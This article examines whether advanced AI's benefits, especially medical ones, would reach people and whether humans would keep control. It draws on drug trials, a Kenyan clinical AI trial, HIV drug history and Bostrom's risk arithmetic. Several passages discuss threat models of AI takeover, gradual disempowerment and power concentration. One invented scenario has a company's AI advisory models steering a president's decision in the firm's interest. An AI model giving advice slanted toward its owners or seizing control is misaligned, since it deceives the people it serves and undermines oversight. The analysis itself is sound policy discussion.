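# Who would benefit from advanced AI, and would people keep control over the outcome?

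## What is the debate about AI's benefits and human control?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring people large benefits, above all through medicine. It may also shift control over economies, governments and culture away from most people, towards AI systems or the few people who direct them. Philosophers, economists, AI researchers and international bodies disagree about how to weigh these possibilities. Some think the benefits are large enough to justify considerable risk. Others think that people who lost control would have no assurance of receiving the benefits, or would lose something important even if they did.

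### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Neither term has an exact boundary. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of powerful technology, uses a somewhat stricter definition of AGI on its project page *AI’s Role in Reshaping Power Distribution*: systems that outperform humans in nearly all economically and strategically important tasks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) deliberately defines both terms loosely because his argument does not depend on their exact boundaries.

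In late 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They still fail at many ordinary professional jobs, and the methods for making them behave as people want remain imperfect.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want. Those people could be the developers, the users, a particular community, or society as a whole, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI. So a system can be well aligned with the company that owns it but badly aligned with everyone else.

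Agency is people's ability, alone or together, to make choices that change what happens to them. The nearest term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is "human autonomy", which includes having "meaningful options available to influence one's circumstances". The options have to make a difference, so a voter who can choose freely between ten candidates has no agency if none of them can change any policy.

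Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Under relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as before, or become richer, while their share of influence shrinks. As a hypothetical example, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy today. If consumers bought twice as much while the economy grew a hundredfold, their spending would fall to 1.4% of the economy. Firms would make nearly everything for someone or something else. Under absolute disempowerment, people lose so much that they struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy is rich.

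In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against people's will. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose power gradually, without a takeover, as firms and governments each find it cheaper to use machines instead of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar process, "passive loss of control", in which people lose control because they come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions.

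Delegation differs from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of getting it back. People who hand a decision to a machine have not reached that point if they can still take it back, but those who can't may have, even if they are alive and prosperous.

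### Three questions and four outcomes

Discussions of AI's benefits often run together three questions that have separate answers:

- Are the gains produced? That is, does AI in fact yield cures, longer lives and cheaper goods?
- Do the gains reach people, including people who own no part of the technology?
- Do people have a say in how AI shapes their lives and societies?

When a UN scientific panel on AI released its first report in July 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, warned that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, went further in the same United Nations (2026) announcement, arguing that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits.

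People can also gain from AI without having a say in important decisions. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* allows that AI might make most people materially better off than the very richest are today, while a handful of rulers make every important decision. Whether that would be a good outcome is debatable, but some evidence suggests that having a choice affects wellbeing separately from income. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that people who leave work voluntarily may fare much better than people forced out of it, even when their material circumstances are the same. Losing a job against one's will is much less serious than losing influence over one's society, so the finding can't settle the larger question, but it gives a reason to consider agency separately from material gains.

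If living conditions can be good or poor, and agency high or low, four outcomes are possible.

Nearly everyone hopes for an outcome in which people have both good conditions and high agency. For example, doctors might cure an eighty-year-old woman's heart disease with a treatment that an AI system designed, and she might then vote in an election that changes which treatments her health service will pay for next. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* describes development in roughly these terms: people should be able to live lives they value, and making choices is both part of that goal and a means to it.

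People could also live in good conditions with little agency. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a hypothetical AGI that spares people the fatigue of making decisions. It chooses their dinner, job, partner and vote, and they become "happy slaves". In this scenario, people willingly give up their agency a little at a time because it is convenient. The well-fed subjects that 80,000 Hours describes also end up with little agency, but they may never have agreed to give it up.

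Now suppose the woman lives in a country whose citizens have voted to forbid superintelligence. The elections are fair, and a later parliament could lift the ban. She dies of her heart disease, which a better medicine might have cured. Agency is high here and conditions are poor, but only compared with what might have been available. Her life is ordinary by the standards of 2026.

The last outcome combines poor conditions with low agency. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, until a family cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming. The family cannot change this, because the markets move too fast for people to take part in or even follow. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence.

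The debate is about the two mixed cases, since hardly anyone disputes which outcome is best and which is worst. Much of it is about whether people would stay comfortable if they had no control. In the version 80,000 Hours describes, people are well off only if the powerful choose to allow it.

### Control by AI systems, or by a few people through AI

The public could lose control in two ways. AI systems might gain control themselves, either through a takeover or as people gradually come to rely on them. Or a few people might hold control by commanding AI systems that remain obedient.

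80,000 Hours uses an invented American company, Apex AI, to illustrate control by a few people. By 2032 Apex has three of the nine seats on a council that directs the country's AI, and it also supplies the council's advisory systems. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council's economic models forecast collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Apex's executives could seize the council outright, but they don't because they have no need to.

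Alignment would do a lot to prevent AI systems from taking control. By itself, it does little to prevent a few people from taking control, and it could make matters worse, because a ruler with obedient machines needs fewer willing human helpers. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI that reliably does what its operators want still gives them immense power by removing their need for everyone else. Conversely, 80,000 Hours notes that people who doubt that their AI is aligned may hesitate to attempt a power grab with it, since the AI might turn on them.

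According to *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post that introduces the 80,000 Hours article, some researchers regard human takeover and AI takeover as two forms of the same thing, a concentration of power. For a person with no say, the difference may matter little, but it matters more for choosing remedies. Auditing AI systems for hidden objectives works against both dangers, while stricter government oversight of AI companies might restrain an ambitious executive but make a power grab easier for an ambitious official.

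### From who gets the money to who decides

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is an early and influential statement about AI's benefits and human control. The list of 23 principles came out of a conference that year and has gathered 5,720 signatures. Principle 14, on shared benefit, states that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and principle 15 states that the prosperity AI creates should go to all of humanity. Under principle 16, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Principle 23 would permit superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

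*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to the shared benefit principle, mostly about ownership. Conn expected those who profit from AI to get better health care and longer lives along with the money. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, read the principle as a declaration, before anyone knows who will build advanced AI first, that the technology is "not a private good". John Havens, who directed an ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the principle to say explicitly that people should benefit regardless of what they can afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried about the principle itself, because a rule that aims to benefit as many people as possible can excuse severe harm to a small group if the total benefit is higher.

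From 2025 the debate focused more on who makes decisions. That January, Kulveit and colleagues noted that existing debate often focused on a small group of humans gaining power, and asked what would happen if much of that power passed to AI systems instead. The UNDP subtitled its 2025 report "A matter of choice". UN News (2026) reported in July that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had warned that governments and ordinary people will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. People still worry about money, and the two concerns overlap because people with no income also have little influence. But the specialised work on control is still small. In an article with figures from around September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration and of one public grant round, worth $4 million.

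### Why medicine is the central example

Medicine is the hardest case for anyone who puts control first. A person might turn down a bigger house to keep a say in public affairs, but it is harder to turn down a cure for a dying parent, and harder still to do so on behalf of other people's parents. Bostrom asks his readers to imagine regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed, or removing every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. He also expects superintelligence to bring therapies that reverse ageing. Nearly everybody wants to avoid Alzheimer's and cancer, even if some may not want to live for centuries.

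Bostrom puts the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. This agrees with *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a regularly updated Our World in Data page that now gives 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 172,600 a day. If advanced AI would prevent some of these deaths, each day of delay means losing people it would have saved. In his models of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom weighs these losses against the chance that more time would make the launch safer.

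The daily figure is an upper limit on the lives lost to a day's delay, since it includes deaths that no medicine would have prevented and people whom no new medicine would have reached. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-designed treatments could prevent half of all deaths at current rates, and that half the people who needed them got them. A day's delay would then lead to about 43,000 preventable deaths, and a year's delay to nearly 16 million. If only one person in ten got the treatments, the daily number would drop to about 8,600. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on whether the gains reach people, as well as on producing them.

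There is no similar daily count for lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on ways to estimate the degree of disempowerment. Without such estimates, anyone comparing a faster path with a slower one can put a number on the lives that might be lost through delay, but can only describe the control that people might lose through haste.

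## What has AI done for medicine so far, and have patients received it?

By late 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had won full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI has reached patients sooner by advising their clinicians. It diagnoses difficult cases very well in simulations, but a large trial with real patients in Kenya found no clear improvement in patients' health. Even an effective treatment can take years to reach poor countries, as HIV drugs did.

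### From an idea to a patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein that plays some part in a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, and test it in cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow, and then a regulator reviews the results. After approval, someone has to agree on a price, pay it, and get the drug to a clinic that can recognise the disease. Research and development alone can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to figures that Bilodeau (2026) quotes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

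AI helps much more at some of these steps than at others:

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Choosing targets, designing molecules, ranking thousands of candidates | Knowledge of what causes the disease |
| Cell and animal tests | Planning experiments and interpreting results | How fast cells and animals grow |
| Phase 1: 20 to 100 people, several months | Rejecting molecules that are likely to be toxic | Watching volunteers for side effects |
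| Phase 2: up to several hundred people, several months to 2 years | Choosing patients who are likely to respond | Whether the target matters in people |
| Phase 3: 300 to 3,000 people, 1 to 4 years | Finding patients, handling data | The length of treatment |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | The strength of the evidence, the regulator's judgement |
| Price | Little, directly | Patents, competition, bargaining |
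| Delivery | Diagnosis and advice in the clinic | Staff, supplies, money, trust |

The trial sizes and durations come from the FDA, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows these drugs. About 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remaining drugs get through phase 3. So only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. AI might help more by picking drugs that work than by finding candidates faster. If it doubled the success rate in phase 2 and nothing else changed, including how long trials take, twice as many drugs would pass all three.

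Rentosertib has gone further along this path than any other leading candidate listed by AIAIAI.FYI for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to choose a protein called TNIK as the target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, so AI seems to have supplied a new idea as well as saving time.

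In an early phase 2 trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. These results are promising, but the groups were small because patients were split across several doses, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years. The phase 3 trial began in September 2026, with about 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Each patient takes the pill or a placebo for a year, and the main results should come in October 2029. Better software might help the centres recruit patients sooner, but it can't shorten the year of treatment, because the trial measures how patients' lungs change over that year.

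### The drugs closest to approval

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to reaching patients. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics, and the FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. AJMC (2025) reported that about 30% had completely clear skin and that the most common side effects were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne. Zasocitinib also beat an existing pill, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026).

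These are good results, but it is debatable how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and scientists already knew the target. Its own head of research, Peter Tummino, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound that Nimbus identified in 2020. There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as AI-discovered. A generous standard makes AI's record look better, but also makes that record weaker evidence of what newer AI systems can do.

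Another candidate, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would get by injection every six months. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make it bind tightly to its target and last longer in the body. Two phase 3 trials are under way, each planned to enroll 786 people, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

Some AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got past an early trial. Bilodeau reports that few AI drugs have entered human trials. Those that have tend to do better than ordinary drugs in phase 1, but that advantage may not last into later phases. One possible reason is that phase 1 mostly tests safety, which depends heavily on the molecule's chemistry, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's biological target helps patients. Even a well-designed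 molecule will fail in phase 2 if the target was wrong.

### A century of progress in a decade?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He hoped that today's children would grow up to think of disease in general the way people now think of scurvy or smallpox.

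The 5 to 10 years start only when what Amodei calls "powerful AI" exists. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. He repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026.

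He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. First, the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Second, many could have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Third, many began as small, poorly funded projects, so lack of money was not the obstacle. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, many copies of an AI system could pursue them at the same time.

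Amodei also gives the factors that would limit even a very intelligent system:

- the speed of the physical world, since cells take time to grow and trials take time to run
- a lack of good data
- the complexity of living things, which makes it hard to predict what a change will do
- human constraints, such as regulation and people's suspicion of new treatments
- the laws of physics

He expects AI to work around the first four of these over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. But because of them he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year.

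Niko McCarty, a writer on biology, thinks Amodei underestimates these limits. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty points out that nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium *E. coli*. Although *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, nobody knows what hundreds of its genes do. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal.

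More intelligence would help with only some of these problems. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A cleverer investigator might have guessed the cause in a week, which supports Amodei. But the investigator would have needed to notice an oily film in a dish, and a system that only reads the data might never learn that the film was there. Amodei would reply that he is imagining a virtual biologist who runs the whole laboratory through robots or human assistants, not a program that analyses other people's results. McCarty and Amodei agree about most of the obstacles but differ over how quickly a very capable AI could get around them, which depends partly on how good the robots and measuring instruments become.

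The results so far can't show whether Amodei's timeline is right. AI systems in late 2026 have some of the abilities on his list but still fail at many ordinary jobs, so it is unclear whether his 5-to-10-year period has begun. Work on the drugs now in trials also began with much weaker AI.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. A drug that works very well should get through faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID did when regulators approved them in nine months. Zasocitinib works well, with around 70% of patients improving, against about 12% on placebo. It will still have taken about seven years to go from a compound on a computer to the FDA's decision. That is much less than 15 years, but far more than the one year Amodei thinks possible. One reason is that people with psoriasis may take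 a pill for years, so regulators want to know about late or rare side effects. This concern would be even stronger for a drug against ageing, which healthy people might take for decades. Amodei accepts that such drugs would need a quicker way to tell whether they work.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

AI that gives medical advice doesn't need a decade of drug development, and its results look more impressive. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, and debate possible diagnoses before settling on one.

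Microsoft tested its diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it diagnosed 83% of them correctly (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). General doctors got 22% right from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases based on records from an American emergency department, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%. It also ordered fewer tests, at an estimated third to half of the cost.

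However, the doctors were generalists, and real hospitals send such hard cases to specialists or teams of them. The study included no specialists, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Access to references alone raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points, and specialist knowledge would presumably have raised it further. 凤凰网 also reported that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying AI models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, and that Microsoft's panel improved the results further. If so, other developers could probably build something similar.

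More importantly, the study was a simulation and did not establish outcomes for patients, as EconoTimes pointed out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### What happened to real patients in Kenya

AI may bring a larger benefit in Kenya, because doctors are scarce there. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, often provide basic care without a senior colleague to consult.

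*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI adviser at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinical officer's notes during the visit and give advice without being asked, including a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. The officer could always ignore the advice. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patients' health and not just clinicians' performance.

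The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. But these are raw figures, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that the AI helped, though it makes a large benefit or a large harm unlikely.

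The AI did improve the officers' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better notes and more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. The tool cost four cents per patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics.

Better decisions didn't lead to clearly better health, possibly because around 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with making her take it seriously. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The child may live much longer as a result, but a 14-day measure might not show any difference.

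Officers also often disregarded good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. An AI that acted without a human in between might have done better on those patients, but about 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, and a human check would have been useful in those cases.

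Even a correct diagnosis often did not lead to treatment. Of the 285 adults whom officers newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, only 59, about one in five, started treatment, and the AI group did no better than the other. Cheap and effective drugs for high blood pressure have existed for decades. A better diagnostic system would do little for the other four in five unless something else changed, such as the cost of the drugs or the patients' willingness to take them every day.

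The trial may understate what AI could do elsewhere, because Penda's clinics already audit their own care and clinics with lower standards might gain more. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is far behind the best systems of late 2026. Agweyu and colleagues regard the result as a measurement of one moment. But a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays, and its AI would be out of date by the time it finished.

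In Kenya the officer made every decision, but a pilot program in the US state of Utah lets an AI system make some. Since October 2026, the system, from the company Nolla Health, has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. People can still take back the decisions they have delegated, because the state can end the pilot. The weekly sample will work as a check only if physicians review it carefully enough to notice problems.

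### Who lives longest now

Existing medicine reaches people very unequally. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported in 2025 that people in the country with the longest life expectancy live 33 years longer, on average, than people in the country with the shortest. Part of this gap comes from differences in clean water, food, safety and education, which AI-designed drugs would do little to change directly.

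There are also large gaps within rich countries. In *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States*, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016) found that the richest 1% of American men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%, and that the gap for women was 10.1 years. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by more than two years for men in the richest 5%, but by only about four months for men in the poorest 5%. Income may not cause the whole difference, since poor health also makes people poorer. Still, the figures show that a country can have some of the best medicine in the world for many years without its poorest people living much longer.

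Amodei is less confident about this part of his forecast than about the science. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else, and he names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles. But he argues that medicine has an unusually good record of reaching people once it exists, a claim that the history of HIV drugs only partly supports.

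### How HIV drugs reached poor countries

The first HIV drug, AZT, went on sale in the United States in 1987 at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 a year. It helped only for a while, because the virus became resistant. In 1996, doctors began combining three drugs, which could suppress the virus for as long as the patient kept taking them. The combination cost about $10,000 to $15,000 a year. In the United States, the death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997.

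Most people with HIV lived in Africa, where hardly anyone could pay that much. In January 2003, seven years after the breakthrough, President George W. Bush told Congress that nearly 30 million Africans had the virus and only 50,000 were getting the medicine they needed. About 4 million of the 30 million needed immediate treatment under the medical guidelines of the time, and little more than one in a hundred of those were getting it. AIDS was then killing around 2 million people a year worldwide.

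The price had already started to fall by then. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Cipla could do this because India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, only on ways of making them. The offer showed that the high price had come mostly from patents, not manufacturing costs. That April, after protests in many countries, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that allowed cheaper imports. Competition between generic manufacturers kept pushing the price down, and by 2023 a year's supply of a better combination cost less than $45.

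Even $350 was too much for the poorest countries. The Global Fund, which pools money from many donors, started work in 2002. Bush launched the US programme PEPFAR in 2003, planning to spend $15 billion over five years. These programmes paid for clinics, laboratories and staff as well as pills. By the end of 2024, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were on treatment, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on the disease.

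In South Africa, politics as well as money kept HIV drugs from patients. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back drugs that it could have supplied. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group that included many people with HIV, took the government to court. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to provide a drug that protects babies from catching the virus from their mothers. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the government's delays caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. South Africans got treatment sooner because patients could organise, protest and win in court.

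Patients had no comparable influence over the foreign governments that paid for their treatment. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in US foreign aid, and within days officials told programmes to stop work. Clinics closed, and health workers lost their jobs. A waiver soon allowed HIV treatment to resume, but it covered drugs to prevent infection only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. By then, many of the organisations that delivered the care had lost staff or funding.

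Interrupting HIV treatment is especially dangerous because the drugs suppress the virus without curing it, and it returns when patients stop taking them. Whoever pays for the drugs therefore has continuing power over the people who need them. In July 2025, UNAIDS estimated that a permanent end to PEPFAR's support would cause about 4 million additional deaths by 2029. That projection was for a complete cut-off, and the United States restored part of the funding.

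The harm depended a good deal on who had been paying. South Africa financed most of its own HIV programme, with only about 17% of the money coming from the US, so the government could keep most patients on treatment. In countries where donors funded most of the HIV budget, patients' treatment depended on the outcome of a US election in which they could not vote.

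## How much risk of catastrophe would longer lives justify?

If a treatment added centuries to people's lives, it might be worth a large risk. Under Bostrom's simplest assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on several assumptions. Bostrom relaxes most of them in later models, but never the assumption that everyone gets the treatment. Without that assumption, the 97% limit can fall to almost zero.

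### Whose lives count, and for how much

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. Suppose a catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, who would otherwise have lived 40 more years each. On this view, the loss is 320 billion years of life, plus anything those people would have gained from better medicine. It doesn't include the later generations who would never be born. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, those generations could be by far the largest part of the loss.

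Much of Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view. In 2003 he argued that even delaying new technology for a very long time could in theory be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In his 2026 paper he adopts the person-affecting view to see what it implies, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later.

Bostrom also uses quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness that halves someone's quality of life counts as 0.5. He counts a year of life after superintelligence as more than a year of ordinary life today, because he expects people to be healthier and richer by then.

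### Where the 97% comes from

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at about one in 1,400 (0.07%), roughly the risk that healthy people in their early twenties face in rich countries today. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average, though some would die in accidents within a decade and others would live for several thousand years.

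Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The chance of survival has to exceed 40 in 1,400, or 2.9%, so x can be anything below about 97%. If ageing proves too hard to stop, and superintelligence gives people 60 years instead of 1,400, the chance of survival would have to exceed 40 in 60, and x would have to be below 33%.

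Bostrom's general formula includes quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the limit is 97% again. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. In the 60-year case, it would rise from 33% to 67%.

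The formula assumes that life after the launch is worth living. When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that he had left out an outcome worse than death, in which AI obeys a few powerful people and everyone else lives in servitude they can't escape. If survivors' lives were a tenth as good as today's, the limit would fall from 97% to 71%. If their lives were worse than death, launching would be a mistake even with no risk of extinction.

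Experts' estimates of the danger are far below 97%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines whether countries might agree to a moratorium out of self-interest, reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. It uses 15% for a wider class of catastrophes that includes a permanent loss of human control. These figures are very uncertain, but both are well below 33%. So if the choice were between launching today and never launching, and the simple model's other assumptions held, the case for launching would be strong.

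### Launching now or later

A third option is to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom compares the decision to choosing when to have risky heart surgery. A patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die of the disease in the meantime.

In his timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and people keep dying at today's rate until the launch. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18%, which saves 2 people in every 100. But about 2.5 people in every 100 die during that year, and 2 of them would have survived a launch at the start of it. The gain and the loss are about equal, so the best wait is only about eight months.

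More precisely, waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. At a tenth a year, this comes to about 19%. Someone who started from a 50% risk would wait 9.4 years to reach that level. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk each year, the level would be 69%, and the same person would launch immediately, since waiting would buy so little. Very fast progress also makes for short waits because the danger soon passes. The longest waits come in between, when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still worth having.

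Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. First, he applies a discount rate of 3%, so each year counts for about 3% less than the year before it, and a year a century from now counts for only about 5% of a year today. The 1,400 years come to about 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people have now. Next, he assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. Finally, he assumes that extra years matter less the more years a person already has. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the second 40 years less than the first.

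The table shows the effect of adding these assumptions one at a time. The waits and the 97% limit are Bostrom's. The waits assume safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year. He doesn't give the other three limits in the second column, but they follow from his assumptions.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
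| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also matter less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The waits change much less than the risk limits do. The 97% figure holds only if people care as much about a year of life in the 31st century as about next year. Those who care less about distant years would accept much less risk. Bostrom takes his estimate of how quickly extra years lose value from health economics research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of 1,400 years.

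All of these waits end before superintelligence is safe. Under the assumptions in the last row, the best time to launch is when superintelligence still has an 18% to 21% chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would harm existing people more than it helped them, because some would die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

### A pause once AGI exists

Safety work will probably progress unevenly. Until AGI exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI arrives, followed by diminishing returns.

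In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The rate rises to 70% a year for about four months after AGI arrives, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. The best pause is about nine months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk.

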